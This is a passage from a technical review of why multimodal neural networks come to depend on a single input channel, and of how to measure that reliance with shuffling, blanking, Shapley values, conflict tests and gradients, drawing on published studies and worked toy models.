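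On the object task, Wu and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total absolute size of the weights, and stronger penalties made the networks more lopsided. The example of 2z and z suggests why. Among the perfect solutions, the one with the smallest total weight is w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0, which ignores the weak input. Its total weight is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the 80:20 solution. The penalty can thus remove the model's backup channel, because that channel adds weight without improving accuracy.

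### Two copies of the same input

Wu and colleagues also ran a control in which both branches received the same input. If different speeds cause the imbalance, identical inputs should give neither branch a consistent advantage. As predicted, the imbalance was distributed symmetrically around zero across runs.

The average could be zero even if every network relied mainly on one copy, since forty networks that depended on the left copy and forty that depended on the right would cancel out. Wu and colleagues plotted the individual runs in histograms and reported large imbalances in many models on every task, but they did not say how many of the runs with duplicated inputs leaned strongly to one side. The control therefore rules out a systematic preference for one copy but does not show how often a single run favours one.

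There are theoretical reasons to expect that some training runs settle on one channel. In the network that Huang and colleagues analysed, one channel's slight lead at the start of training grows into a large one, even when the signals are equally strong. For a system with two identical cameras, this would mean that retraining with a new random seed could change which camera the system cannot work without.

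Even a score of zero in a single run is ambiguous, because the imbalance is a difference between two rates. It is zero when neither branch needs the other, and also when each branch fails without the other. A network of the first kind would still work after losing either camera, while a network of the second kind would fail.

### What happens to the neglected channel

If the dominant channel removes the error too soon, the neglected channel's encoder should end up poorly trained, not just ignored by later layers. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) reports a direct test of this on two sets of video clips, with modalities that included optical flow, a record of how the pixels move from one frame to the next. The researchers took encoders from networks trained jointly on two modalities, fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's output, and compared the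 accuracy with that of encoders trained on one modality alone.

| Dataset and channel | Encoder trained alone | Encoder trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, audio | 45.2% | 43.4% |
| VGG-Sound, video frames | 23.2% | 15.6% |
| UCF101, video frames | 77.1% | 75.7% |
| UCF101, optical flow | 75.0% | 48.1% |

In both datasets, joint training barely affected one encoder and made the other much worse. On UCF101, optical flow alone is nearly as accurate as the frames alone, so a lack of information cannot explain the optical-flow encoder's decline. The joint figures are for encoders combined with a linear layer, the simplest method. With an attention mechanism instead, the optical-flow encoder's accuracy fell to 7.7%.

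Much of the settling on one channel seems to happen early in training. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) examines three systems that look for defects in colour and depth images. All three suppressed one modality, although that modality performed well when trained alone. Blurring the input images during early training caused damage that extra training did not repair.

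*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes similar lasting effects with channels of the same kind, such as the two images of a stereo pair. Neither channel was inherently easier or more informative, so differences between modalities cannot be the whole explanation. The effects appeared in the networks' performance, in *polarization*, where individual units respond mainly to one source, or in both. The researchers conclude that the first, transient stage of learning settles how a deep network uses its sources, and they advise training on all modalities from the start.

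*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) partly contradicts that advice. It recommends training each modality separately first, provided that the amounts are right. In its experiments on audio and video recordings of actors expressing emotions, different amounts of separate training gave the encoders very unequal strengths before joint training began. The redundancy between them generally increased with more separate training, but the synergy rose and fell. According to both works, the network's early state has a large effect on the outcome, so an arbitrary head start could be as harmful as none.

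### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why one channel is faster to learn than another by separating two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. For example, the inputs z and 2z are equally predictive, but 2z is more available.

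Their synthetic data contained two features, both hidden in a list of 100 numbers. The core feature alone predicted the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature alone did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, by a factor of up to 64 in the experiments on network depth. In other experiments, they made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through extra nonlinear layers. Since the best possible classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent, they counted only reliance beyond that level as bias.

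When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification of that feature, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks than in shallow ones, and in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a very wide two-layer network with ReLU activations. The network is biased towards the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ, where μ is how far the feature's average in each class lies from the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this rule, the network favours the less reliable feature once that feature is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the rule gives the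 direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

For linear networks, the same theory predicts no bias, which seems to contradict the example of 2z and z. The difference probably arises because the features in the experiments were not copies of each other. When each feature makes some mistakes that the other does not, a single set of weights is best, and a linear model that trains for long enough will reach it whatever the scale of the inputs. Amplifying an input then only makes its final weight smaller. With exact copies, no single set of weights is best, so the result depends on how fast each weight grows. The theory also describes networks so wide that the weights hardly move during training, which rules out the runaway growth of the two-layer model.

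Size is one form of availability in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable clue. In photographs of birds, another ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified. The network identified more birds correctly against misleading backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

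The distinction suggests why a network might favour lidar over cameras for locating cars. Lidar supplies distances directly, whereas a network has to work them out from an image over many layers. A robot's joint angle readings are similarly explicit. In both cases, camera images may contain the same information in a less available form.

A network can stop relying mainly on the feature it learned first if that feature leads to errors. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to sort coloured digits into two groups. The networks quickly learned to use colour as a shortcut, and only later came to rely mainly on the digit itself. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias towards colour, although the noise contained no information about the answer. Training on smaller batches of examples, which makes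 the training process noisier, reduced the bias. The researchers' theory of why smaller batches have this effect assumes that the network contains separate subnetworks for the two features.

### Noisy features and shared neurons

Chaudhuri and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that modality collapse happens because features from different modalities share neurons in the layers where the channels meet. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. Suppose one such neuron carries a useful feature from the lidar and a noisy feature from the camera. Turning the neuron up lets in the camera's noise, while turning it down loses the lidar feature. Training cannot adjust the two separately, so the noise stays and masks the camera's useful features. The camera then appears to add nothing, and the network stops using it.

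Chaudhuri and colleagues derive a lower limit on the share of neurons that mix modalities. For m modalities whose encoders have outputs of equal size, this limit is 1 − 1/m, or a half for two modalities and two thirds for three. They describe the share as growing quadratically with the number of modalities, but with equal sizes it levels off. They attribute the mixing to a known tendency of gradient descent to concentrate its updates in a few directions, which leaves too few independent directions for each feature to have its own. Their proof assumes that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the answer, and they leave open the more realistic case of unequal features.

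In their main experiments, they predict patients' outcomes from several kinds of data in hospital records. One experiment compared two versions of the encoder for the modality that collapses, one that learned only through the shared layers and one that also had its own training objective. The first did worse, and the gap widened as they added modalities. This fits the idea of shared neurons, but a difference in learning speed would also leave the neglected encoder undertrained.

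Another experiment distinguishes between the explanations better. Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the neglected modality more and more weight to force the network to use it, then measured the rank of the combined representation, which is the number of independent directions it uses. Near a weight of 4, the rank dropped sharply and fell below that of a network trained on a single modality. A late start alone doesn't obviously explain why extra weight would do this. The result shows that the network combined the modalities badly, but because rank doesn't measure accuracy, it doesn't show how much useful information the network lost.

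They also added noise to the weakest modality during training, at rates from 5% to 50%, and existing models did notably worse as the noise increased. Methods that gave the features separate directions, including one called basis reallocation, made the models more resistant to the noise. A noisier channel carries less information anyway, so the decline alone is weak evidence for shared neurons. Separating the features improved results on the same noisy data, which is stronger evidence.

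The two explanations cover different cases. In the example of 2z and z, there is no noise and the channels share no neurons before the final sum, yet one channel ends up with 99.3% of the prediction. Differences in speed alone can therefore produce near-total reliance on one channel. They also explain the role of signal strength and why nearly redundant channels have the longest delay before they are learned. Shared neurons better explain why a noisy modality can remain useless even after someone forces the network to use it, and why adding modalities can make matters worse.

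They also make different predictions about whether a network that has lost its main channel can learn to use the neglected one. If the neglected channel was merely slower to learn, the weights on its path are still close to their random starting values, and more training on that channel alone should make it useful. If its features share neurons with noise, the path may already hold useful information, but further training will help only if the network can separate the features from the noise.

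## How to measure which channel a model uses

When two channels always agree, a model's answers on ordinary data cannot show which one it uses. Suppose that a label is +1 or −1 equally often, and that two inputs both always equal the label. Training on such data could produce any of these models:

- Model A answers with input 1 and ignores input 2. If input 1 is blank, it guesses.
- Model B adds the inputs and answers with the sign of the total. If the total is zero, it guesses.
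- Model C answers +1 only if both inputs are +1, and otherwise answers −1.

All three models get every ordinary example right, so testing on ordinary examples can't distinguish them. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. The models differ only on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, such as +1 paired with −1 or with a blank, so a tester has to create them. The table gives each model's accuracy when the tester shuffles an input (swaps its values at random between examples) or blanks it (sets it to zero).

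| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input 1 shuffled | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Input 2 shuffled | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Input 1 blank | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Input 2 blank | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An engineer would want Model B, which still works with either input alone, over Model C, which needs both. If each sensor fails on 1% of trips, Model C fails on about 2%, so it is less reliable than a model with a single sensor.

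*Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the identification problem in real classifiers. The networks classified aircraft by role, such as fighter or large transport, from satellite images with colour and near-infrared channels. Every network scored between 91.8% and 92.5%, including those that used only colour or only near-infrared, so the channels were almost completely redundant for this task. Shuffling showed that the early-fusion networks relied more on colour and the late-fusion networks more on near-infrared.

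A plausible explanation is that colour takes up three of the four input layers in early fusion but only half of the features in late fusion. But this explanation failed for networks that labelled each pixel as building, water and so on. The late-fusion network relied even less on near-infrared than the early-fusion one, although Godfrey and colleagues trained only one of each. Reliance is hard to guess from a network's design, so it has to be measured.

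### Shuffling and the perceptual score

A shuffled channel still contains realistic values, but they no longer say anything about the right answer. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned shuffling into a measure of reliance on a modality:

perceptual score of j = [Acc(all) − Acc(j shuffled)] / Z

Acc is accuracy, and Z makes scores comparable. With Z = 1, the score is the drop in accuracy. *Task normalization* sets Z to 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, so the same drop gives a higher score when that strategy already does well. *Model normalization* sets Z to the model's own accuracy, so that a better model does not get a higher score just because it has more accuracy to lose. For example, Model A's score on input 1 is 50 points without normalization, 100% with task normalization and 50% with model normalization.

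Gat and colleagues applied the score to systems that answer questions about images. CSS was the most accurate system they tested on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose mix of answers differs between training and testing so that memorizing the common answers should not help. On yes-or-no questions, CSS scored 83.11% with the right images, 82.52% with shuffled images, and 43.84% with shuffled questions, so it was answering almost entirely from the question.

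CSS creates extra training examples by masking parts of images and questions. Gat and colleagues suspected that these examples helped mainly by changing the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers. To check, they trained an older system, LMH, on examples with the new proportions but unaltered images and questions. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, compared with 57.89% for CSS, so the changed proportions account for nearly all of the improvement.

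In another case, a system that judged answers to questions about social situations in videos scored 67.38%. It lost about 10 points when they shuffled the answers but only about 3 when they shuffled the videos. To confirm this result, they trained a new classifier on the answers alone, and it scored 68.65%, more than the full system. Correct answers tended to sound positive and wrong ones negative, and an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier reached 66.7% with no training on the task.

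A score near zero shows that a model makes little use of a channel, but not why. Gat and colleagues shuffled the image captions given to systems that answer questions in a dialogue about an image. The systems lost at most 1.2 points, which Gat and colleagues took as a sign that the caption was redundant. It may have been, but Model A also scores zero on input 2, which contains the whole answer. Gat and colleagues also expect two modalities that explain the label equally well to get similar scores. That holds for Models B and C but not for Model A, because the score depends on what the model learned as well as on the data.

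Shuffling input 1 also gives Models B and C the same score. The shuffled input is still right on half of the examples and contradicts input 2 on the other half. When the inputs conflict, Model B answers at random and Model C always answers −1, so each is right half the time. Scoring each label separately distinguishes the models, since Model B scores 75% on both labels, while Model C scores 100% when the label is −1 and 50% when it is +1.

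A shuffling test mixes ordinary examples with conflicts, in proportions that depend on the task. Half of the shuffled examples contain a conflict when there are two equally common classes, and 90% do when there are ten. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that exchanges within a class and exchanges between classes can change the score in opposite directions and cancel out. For example, replacing a blurred picture of a dog with a clear picture of another dog could correct a mistake, while replacing it with a picture of a cat could cause one. Reporting the two kinds of exchange separately avoids this problem.

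### Blanking

Blanking imitates a dead sensor. In the example, unlike shuffling, it distinguishes Model B from Model C, because Model B keeps its full accuracy and Model C drops to chance.

The result depends on what the tester puts in the channel's place. Suppose the placeholder for input 1 is +1 instead of 0. Model B then scores 75%, because it guesses whenever input 2 is −1. Model C scores 100%, because its answer then depends only on input 2. The ranking has reversed, but both results are correct. Sending zeros and being stuck at +1 are different sensor faults, and each model handles only one of them.

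Zero is often a convenient placeholder, but a network won't necessarily treat it as "no information". Wu and colleagues instead used the channel's average over the training data to compute their conditional utilization rate. Gat and colleagues preferred shuffling partly because it doesn't require choosing a placeholder value. When the purpose is to prepare for a particular fault, though, that choice is useful because the tester can use whatever the real system would send during that fault.

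Some blanking measures track changes in the model's output instead of its accuracy. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops each of two modalities in turn and adds up how far the scores for the possible answers move. Each modality's share of the model's dependence is its total divided by the sum of both totals. This requires no labels, so it can run on new data. But the scores can move a lot without causing any mistakes. If Model B's output is the sum of its inputs, blanking one of them halves the output on every example without changing any answers. The shares also can't distinguish Model B from Model C, because both models treat their two inputs alike, which makes every share one half.

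### Shapley values

Blanking one channel at a time can make a model appear not to rely on any of them. Model B loses no accuracy when only input 1 or only input 2 is blanked, so its measured reliance on each is zero, but its accuracy falls to chance when both are blanked. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid this problem because they are calculated from every combination of channels.

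Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the general formula. To find a channel's Shapley value, add the channels one at a time in every possible order, record how much the score changes when this channel joins, and average the changes. With two channels there are two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

where φ₁ is the Shapley value of input 1 and v is the accuracy with only the listed inputs present. The table gives the results when absent inputs are set to zero.

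| Model | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25 | 25 |

The two Shapley values add up to the total gain from having both inputs, which is 50 points here. They show Model A's dependence on input 1 but cannot distinguish Model B from Model C. Model B gains all 50 points from whichever input is added first, while Model C gains them from whichever is added second. Averaging over the two orders hides this difference, which matters most for brittleness.

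The accuracies in the table still contain the missing information, and a second formula extracts it:

interaction = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

The interaction is 0 for Model A, −50 for Model B and +50 for Model C. A negative value means that the inputs can substitute for each other, and a positive value means that the model needs them together. If there are few enough channels, it is even better to publish the accuracy for every combination of channels, because the number of combinations doubles with each added channel. A car with six cameras and a lidar has 128 combinations.

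### Conflict between channels

In a conflict test, the tester records which channel the model's answer follows. Model A always follows input 1. Models B and C each follow it half the time, but Model B chooses at random and Model C always answers −1. Again, the tester can only tell them apart by breaking down the results.

Conflict tests measure which channel takes priority, but a model can prioritize a channel it does not need. For example, a hypothetical Model D answers from input 1 unless that input is blank, and then it answers from input 2. It behaves exactly like Model A in a conflict test, but performs just as well when either input is blank. Wang and colleagues' sentiment model used its transcript in much the same way. It followed misleading words but performed fairly well without any words.

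Conflict tests are hard to interpret when one channel is more informative, because a model that follows clear text over an unclear recording may be weighing the evidence sensibly. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tried to remove this ambiguity. They chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or thunder, and presented each one in a video, a sound clip and a written description. People given only one of the three recognized the subject 93–95% of the time, whichever one it was. The researchers then asked models for a fact about the subject, such as how many strings a guitar has, so a model had to identify the subject first.

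Researchers tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 255 questions with text, video and audio. They ran each question under eight conditions, replacing every possible combination of channels, from none to all three, with material about other subjects. Replacing the text alone lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing the audio had very little effect.

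When only one channel is replaced, the other two still agree on the right subject. The models therefore had enough information to answer, so the drop for text is evidence of brittleness. It is less certain that the models underuse audio they could understand. People recognized all three channels about equally well, but a model with a poor audio encoder might not, and GPT-4o-mini worked only from a written description of the sound. Testing each model on each channel alone would show how much of the imbalance comes from the encoders.

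Al Nazi and colleagues also define Shapley values for these conditions, counting a channel as absent when it has been replaced. These values can differ greatly from ones based on blanking, because a replaced channel misleads the model in a way that a blank one does not.

### From conflict to suppression

In the best-known conflict test, published in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People usually classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, usually classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks are inherently biased towards texture.

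*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test favoured this result. The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline from the second object. It covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained much more texture than shape. Human participants chose their answers from buttons showing silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More generally, a network may follow the more prominent of two conflicting cues even if it doesn't need that cue in ordinary pictures.

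Their alternative is *cue suppression*, which weakens one cue without adding a contradictory one. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and suppressed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 pictures in 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the networks and people kept.

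| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The convolutional network ResNet50 lost far more accuracy when local shapes in the images were disrupted than when textures were smoothed. Changing only the training recipe more than doubled the accuracy it kept when local shapes were disrupted, so the architecture alone does not determine this reliance. CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on captioned images, came closest to the human results. Burgert and colleagues conclude that what the earlier test measured as reliance on texture may have been reliance on local shape.

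The treatments were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between cues. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. ResNet50 might have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed more texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could themselves lower a network's accuracy.

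Comparing people and networks on images altered in the same way avoids the problem that different alterations can be unequally strong. When the texture was smoothed, ResNet50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy, whereas people lost about a fiftieth. This supports one part of the older finding, that the network depends on texture more than people do, although texture is probably not what the network depends on most.

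Burgert and colleagues then tested one design, ResNet50, on several kinds of image. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, and many networks for medical images depended on colour. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended unusually strongly on texture, probably because a field or a residential area has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. A reliance measurement from one domain may therefore not apply in another, even for the same design.

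### Gradients and attention

Running a model on many altered inputs takes time, so some researchers estimate reliance from quantities inside the network. One such quantity is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. A channel gets a high gradient score if a small change to it would change the output a lot.

Gradients cannot separate Model B from Model C either. Both can be built by adding the two inputs and answering +1 if the total is above a threshold, which is 0 for Model B and 1.5 for Model C. The threshold is the only difference between the robust model and the fragile one, and it doesn't affect the gradient of the total, which is 1 for each input in both models.

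*Attention weights* have the same limitation. In a transformer, they determine how much of each part of the input a layer mixes into its result. Models B and C could both give each input a weight of ½ and differ only in whether they then compare the average with 0 or with 0.75. In a deep network, a low weight on the image positions in a later layer does not prove that the image is unimportant, because earlier layers may have moved information from the image into the text positions. A high weight can also mislead, because later layers may discard what the attention brings in.

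These scores can still be useful if researchers check them against interventions. In *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series*, Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues (2026) wanted a wearable device to decide whether to drop a faulty sensor stream or only turn it down. A device can have ten streams, and trying every combination during use would be too slow, so they estimate reliance during training. They measure the size of the training loss's gradient in the layer that first processes each stream. Each stream's share of the total is its reliance score.

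They state that one has to test whether these shares reflect the model's real dependence on each channel. In one such test, on physical-activity recognition data, removing the accelerometers lowered the model's score more than removing the skin-temperature sensor did, as the gradients had indicated.

Gradients can rank the channels correctly but get their proportions wrong. In the one-layer model with inputs 2z and z, the gradients for the two weights stay in the ratio 2:1 during training, so the strong input's share of the gradient is 67%, but it supplies 80% of the final prediction. Once the model fits the data perfectly, both gradients are zero, although the model still depends on the strong input just as much. Proportions matter for the wearable device because it drops the faulty streams only if the healthy ones account for a large enough share of the model's reliance.

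### The objection to unnatural inputs

Shuffling and blanking often produce inputs that could not occur in reality. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate because its training data contained none. They argue that scores based on such outputs can be badly misleading.

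One demonstration of this used data generated from a known formula with ten inputs. The first five had equal effects on the target, but inputs 1 and 2 were strongly correlated with each other. Shuffling each input in turn gave the five equal importance in a linear model. In random forests and neural networks, the same test ranked inputs 1 and 2 above the other three, and often above an input whose effect was 20% larger.

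To see the cause in a simpler case, suppose that the target depends only on input 1 and that input 2 is closely correlated with input 1. The training data then contain no examples with a high input 1 and a low input 2. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, fills this gap with averages from the nearest data on either side, so its output there varies with input 2. Shuffling input 2 moves many examples into the gap, which makes input 2 appear important even though the target does not depend on it.

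Several alternatives keep the test inputs realistic. One is to remove the channel and retrain. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that this compares two different models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the channel. In the three-model example, retraining without input 1 gives a model that uses input 2 and scores 100%. This would suggest that input 1 is unimportant, although Model A cannot work without it. Retraining does show how well a model can perform with the remaining channel, which is the baseline needed to call Model A brittle.

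Another alternative is to restrict the shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predict a channel from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. They do this on a transformed scale, which keeps the new values within the range of the real data. If the channels' joint distribution has a suitable form, the new examples follow the same distribution as the originals.

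This method measures a model's use of information that only one channel has. If one channel is an exact copy of another, each can be predicted perfectly from the other, so there is nothing left to shuffle and the score is zero. Models A, B and C would all score zero on both inputs. A method that stays within the range of ordinary data cannot solve the identification problem, because these models behave identically throughout that range.

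Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the use of unnatural combinations with an example that is essentially Model A. Two inputs are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the output equals input 1. The average output is ½, so when both inputs are 1, the output is ½ above average, and the Shapley values divide that ½ between the two inputs. The table shows these values for two ways of filling in an absent input.

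| How to fill in the absent input | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With values that occur alongside the present input | ¼ | ¼ |
| With values from the whole dataset | ½ | 0 |

The realistic method gives input 2 half the credit, although the model never uses it. Janzing and colleagues argue that the inputs to a program are the causes of its output, however the measured things are related in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, a tester should therefore set it independently of the others. This can create impossible combinations, but the program still produces a definite output for them.

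Chen and colleagues think the right method depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, the explanation should be true to the model. When the researchers set applicants' most important features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much more if they had chosen those features with independent filling rather than realistic filling. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any one model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the researchers found more of the causal genes with realistic filling.

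Brittleness is a property of the model, so measuring it requires changing each input independently of the others. The random forest's response to an irrelevant input accurately shows how the forest behaves, even though it is misleading about the world. If the sensor for that input failed alone, the forest's predictions would go wrong.

Part of the objection remains, because only some impossible inputs resemble faults. A lidar that freezes and keeps sending an old scan produces much the same mismatch as shuffling does. But a camera is unlikely to suddenly show a different city, and a model's failure on such inputs may be weak evidence of how it handles a dirty lens. The altered inputs need to resemble the failures of interest, even when those failures look nothing like ordinary data.

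### Reliance across equally accurate models

A measurement on one trained model does not show what another equally accurate model would do. Fisher and colleagues address this with *model class reliance*. They first define the reliance of a single model f on a channel as a ratio:

MR(f) = (average loss with the channel shuffled) / (average loss on ordinary data)

One measure of a model's reliance on a channel is the ratio of its loss after shuffling that channel to its ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. The difference between the two losses is another option, and it is necessary for perfect models such as A, B and C because their ordinary loss is zero.

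They then consider all the models of a given type whose loss is within a small margin ε of a reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance among these models:

[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ]

Every good model of this type needs the channel if even the smallest value is high, and none relies on it much if even the largest is low. In the three-model example, Model A loses 50 points when input 1 is shuffled, while a counterpart that uses only input 2 loses nothing. No perfect model can lose more than 50 points, because the shuffled input is still correct on half of the examples. The range for each input is therefore 0 to 50 points.

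The range can be even wider for numerical predictions. With the inputs 2z and z, every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 predicts z perfectly. Shuffling the strong input gives an average squared error of 8w₁², which is 0 for a model that uses only the weak input, 1.28 for the one-layer model with w₁ = 0.4, and 2 for a model that uses only the strong input. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1, so relying on a shuffled input can be worse than using no input at all.

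The range also extends beyond 2. The weights w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −9 also predict perfectly, because their large contributions cancel, but shuffling the strong input gives an error of 200. There is no upper limit unless the tester restricts the size of the weights, as Fisher and colleagues do for some of their model types.

Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect the program, so they examined the models that predicted its scores nearly as well as their best one. The results suggested that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the main influences on the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models relied on those variables as much as COMPAS did.

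Methods exist for calculating the range of possible reliance on a channel for linear models and some more flexible ones, but they don't yet cover neural networks. A practical substitute is to train several networks with different random seeds and designs and compare their reliance. Godfrey and colleagues' aircraft classifiers provide a small-scale example. This comparison covers only the models that training happens to produce, so the full range may be wider.

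### What a reliance report should state

A reliance report should identify the trained model and the data, and define what counts as a channel. It should also describe the intervention in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the placeholder value, the rule for exchanging values, or the filter strength.

A report should give unnormalized accuracies for every combination of channels where practical. Breaking them down by class can reveal a model like C. If the intervention is random, the report should also give the variation over several repetitions. Results from several training runs are valuable too, because another run may produce a model that relies on a different channel.

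A model's measured reliance on one channel also depends on the quality of the others. Gat and colleagues tested a system that estimates the size of a crowd from a picture and a sound recording. Shuffling the sound lowered its score by 3.8 points with high-quality pictures and by 5.9 points with low-quality ones. Testing only with high-quality pictures would have understated how much the system relies on sound when the pictures are poor.

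Finally, the report needs an estimate of how accurate a model can be using only the remaining channels. For Model C, it could state that setting input 1 to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, that all the errors occur when the label is +1, and that a model trained on input 2 alone scores 100%. The last result shows that input 2 contains enough information for full accuracy, so the whole drop is due to brittleness.

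## Multimodal classifiers and language models that lose a channel

*Do More Modalities Always Help?*, published in October 2026, includes a text-only baseline for each of its 27 combinations of model and dataset, so it can separate brittleness from lost information. The tasks were to decide whether a meme is hateful, decide whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence, and classify a chest X-ray with its report. Most of the models' components are several years old, and the newest, the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, dates from 2024.

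### Worse than a model trained on text alone

Each text-only model had the same design and pretrained starting weights as its multimodal partner, but it received a blank in place of the image throughout training. When the researchers removed the image at test time, both models received the same input. The multimodal model still had the lower average score in all 27 settings, so losing the image's information doesn't explain the gap by itself.

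The text-only score splits the loss into two parts:

loss from removing the image = (both inputs − text-only model) + (text-only model − image removed)

The first difference estimates how much the image contributed. The second measures brittleness, the multimodal model's shortfall on the text it still had. The table gives F1 scores for four of the settings. SNLI-VE is the dataset of pictures and sentences. Cross-attention is a fusion method in which each channel's features draw on the other's, and BLIP-2 is a vision-language model from 2023.

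| Model and dataset | Both inputs | Text-only model | Image removed | Image's worth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 0.41 | 10.78 |
| Cross-attention, X-rays | 84.57 | 80.97 | 80.00 | 3.60 | 0.97 |
| Cross-attention, SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| BLIP-2, SNLI-VE | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 | 4.21 | 6.87 |

The models lost an average of 4.74 points without the image. The image's worth accounts for 1.43 of those points, and the shortfall accounts for the other 3.31, or about 70%.

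The consistent shortfall is less impressive for the memes, where five of the nine shortfalls are under half a point, about as large as the variation between training runs. On SNLI-VE, every shortfall is at least 2.37 points, well above that variation. Cross-attention produced both the largest shortfall (20.29 points) and the smallest (0.08), with different encoders and datasets. Where the shortfall was smallest, the multimodal and text-only models had tied at 66.93, so the image was adding nothing in the first place.

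Text is the more informative channel on SNLI-VE, but the cross-attention model still lost 20 points when the images were removed. Losing a channel that adds little information can therefore lower a model's score substantially. Removing the text also hurt the model, which then scored 64.48, below the 68.74 of a model trained on images alone.

Results were similar on A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test about photographs. The multimodal model scored 50.79% with both inputs and 38.94% with the image blanked out, while the text-only model scored 47.17%. Blanking the image therefore lowered accuracy by almost 12 points, even though the multimodal model had beaten the text-only model by less than 4. Shuffling the images lowered accuracy to 39.85%, so blanks are not the only replacement that causes a large drop. Blanks may still confuse the network, since a wrong picture can lower accuracy for a different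 reason, by misleading it.

When the image is missing, the models' errors begin before the final decision. The researchers averaged the internal features of each class and checked which average each example was closer to. In the layers that combine text and image features, the examples that the model would get wrong were already closer to the wrong class's average. The performance loss also tended to be larger when joint training had rotated the main directions of those layers' weights further.

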